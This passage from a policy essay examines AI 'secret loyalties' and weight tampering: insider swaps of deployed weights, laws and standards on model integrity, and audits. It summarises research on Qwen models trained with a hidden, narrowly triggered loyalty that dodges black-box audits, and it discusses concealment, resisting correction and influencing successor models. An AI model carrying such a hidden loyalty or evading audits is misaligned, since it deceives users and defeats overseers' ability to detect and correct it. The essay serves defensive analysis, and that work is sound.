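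Payment can also compromise an auditor. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits to use their models. AVERI's Carly Tryens argues for audits inside a secure enclave, which gives auditors deep access without the company handing everything over. This could let an auditor hash a company's weights without taking a copy.

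### Laws and standards

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. "Adequate" could include protection against swaps, but the Act doesn't explicitly require these developers to compare deployed weights with a reference copy.

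The Act is more explicit about high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment or critical infrastructure. It calls for resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs, and for measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. An executive who approves a compromised model is neither unauthorised nor a third party, so that wording fits an intruder much better. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*.

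The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the insider problem. Its security measures include background checks on people with read or write access to unreleased weights, and checks for tampering in training data. It also treats sabotage by a model as an insider threat. Companies that sign the code send safety and security reports to the EU's AI Office, which could ask them to include reference hashes.

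California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This wording is unusually direct about integrity. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use.

SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a swap that slanted political answers for a month might not be reportable on that ground. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which could help if their boss orders the change. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires written safety and security plans, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

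Most relevant US federal work is voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme on AI agents that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched in February 2026, which includes research on agents' security and identity. Reliable agent identities would make it easier to tell from a log which agent changed a prompt or a deployment script, but not whether a person had told it to.

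CAISI also tests models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations and new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that it can measure dangerous abilities. Those weights may legitimately differ from the public release, so a good result doesn't show which model customers receive. If the developer registered the hashes of both versions and documented the difference, the result would be easier to connect to the deployed model.

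The SL5 security standard is named after the highest of the five levels in RAND's framework, which ranks how well a company protects its weights by how capable an attacker it can withstand. Measures that keep a state from copying weights will usually make them harder to overwrite too. But RAND's framework is about theft, so Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary guidance on integrity.

Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who reported to the board could hold the reference hashes and refuse a chief executive's request to change them. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company would not break the law by declining to give its auditor this role.

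Congress has also considered bills that would allow emergency intervention. Pistillo and colleagues mention the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and argue that governments can't use such powers well without knowing how much authority companies have given to AI agents. The first priority in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Deterrence could discourage foreign states, but it would do less to restrain a company's own leaders.

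### How urgent is the threat?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers have neglected this problem. When a company openly builds a loyalty into its model, customers can leave and regulators can object. A secret loyalty is designed to avoid that scrutiny, so the paper calls for technical methods to find it.

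The main experimental support comes from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained three sizes of an open Qwen model, the largest with 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician under narrow conditions. The models otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. They tested several auditing methods that don't use the weights, including an automated auditor that questions the model.

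That is a warning about audits, but encouraging a user in a narrow situation is very different from planning on someone's behalf for months. Forethought considers these attacks potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, and wants work on defences to begin before then. A reader of Banerjee's post on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection that language models lack the continuity people have, so it is unclear what loyalty would mean for them. The researchers partly address this by basing their definitions on a model's outputs and actions, which a tester can observe without settling what the model "wants".

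Banerjee's post sets out three conditions for a catastrophe. Someone must be able to train the loyalty they intend into a model, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. He thinks models already meet the first condition or soon will. He is least certain about concealment, because developers can monitor a model's reasoning and cut off private channels. The third condition could be met when AI trains its own successors. He predicts that such a catastrophe will become a serious risk within a few years.

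Banerjee thinks an attacker who plants a loyalty midway through training would have to teach the model to resist correction. An attacker who swaps in finished weights can skip that step, but the loyalty may not survive the company's next update. To keep it in place, the attacker has to repeat the swap or use the compromised model to influence its successor.

Banerjee also gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident:

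- Defenders may be able to copy the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves. He calls this a weak claim.
- The attacker will probably instruct an AI researcher in ordinary language, so defenders can search people's chat logs.
- A loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to be in another's, so the models can check each other.
- Catching an attacker once can remove them for good, although this works less well against states.
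- There are few plausible beneficiaries, perhaps 25 of high priority, so testers can try each one.

Some of these advantages are weaker when an executive makes the swap. Someone who can bypass monitoring may be able to keep their own chats out of the search, and an attacker who trains the replacement on outside hardware leaves no chats inside the company. Cross-checking also requires a rival of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead.

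The short list of beneficiaries is still useful. Testing whether a model favours any of 25 people, in 200 situations each, takes 5,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 people takes 400,000, which software could run. The tests would catch a broad loyalty more readily than one that only a password activates. If a model did favour one person, investigators could also start with that person.

Secret loyalties could still be hard to defend against, even if all five advantages hold and make them easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Banerjee doubts that companies have the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

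How soon a company should adopt each control depends partly on its price. Recording all training data in a form nobody can alter is expensive, so a company that doubts Banerjee's forecast has some reason to wait. Forethought expects that companies will more likely than not have such records by the time the danger becomes catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier. Requiring a second approval for a release and sending the release's hash to an outsider are much cheaper, and the Grok edits show that people already make unauthorised changes when a company does not prevent them.
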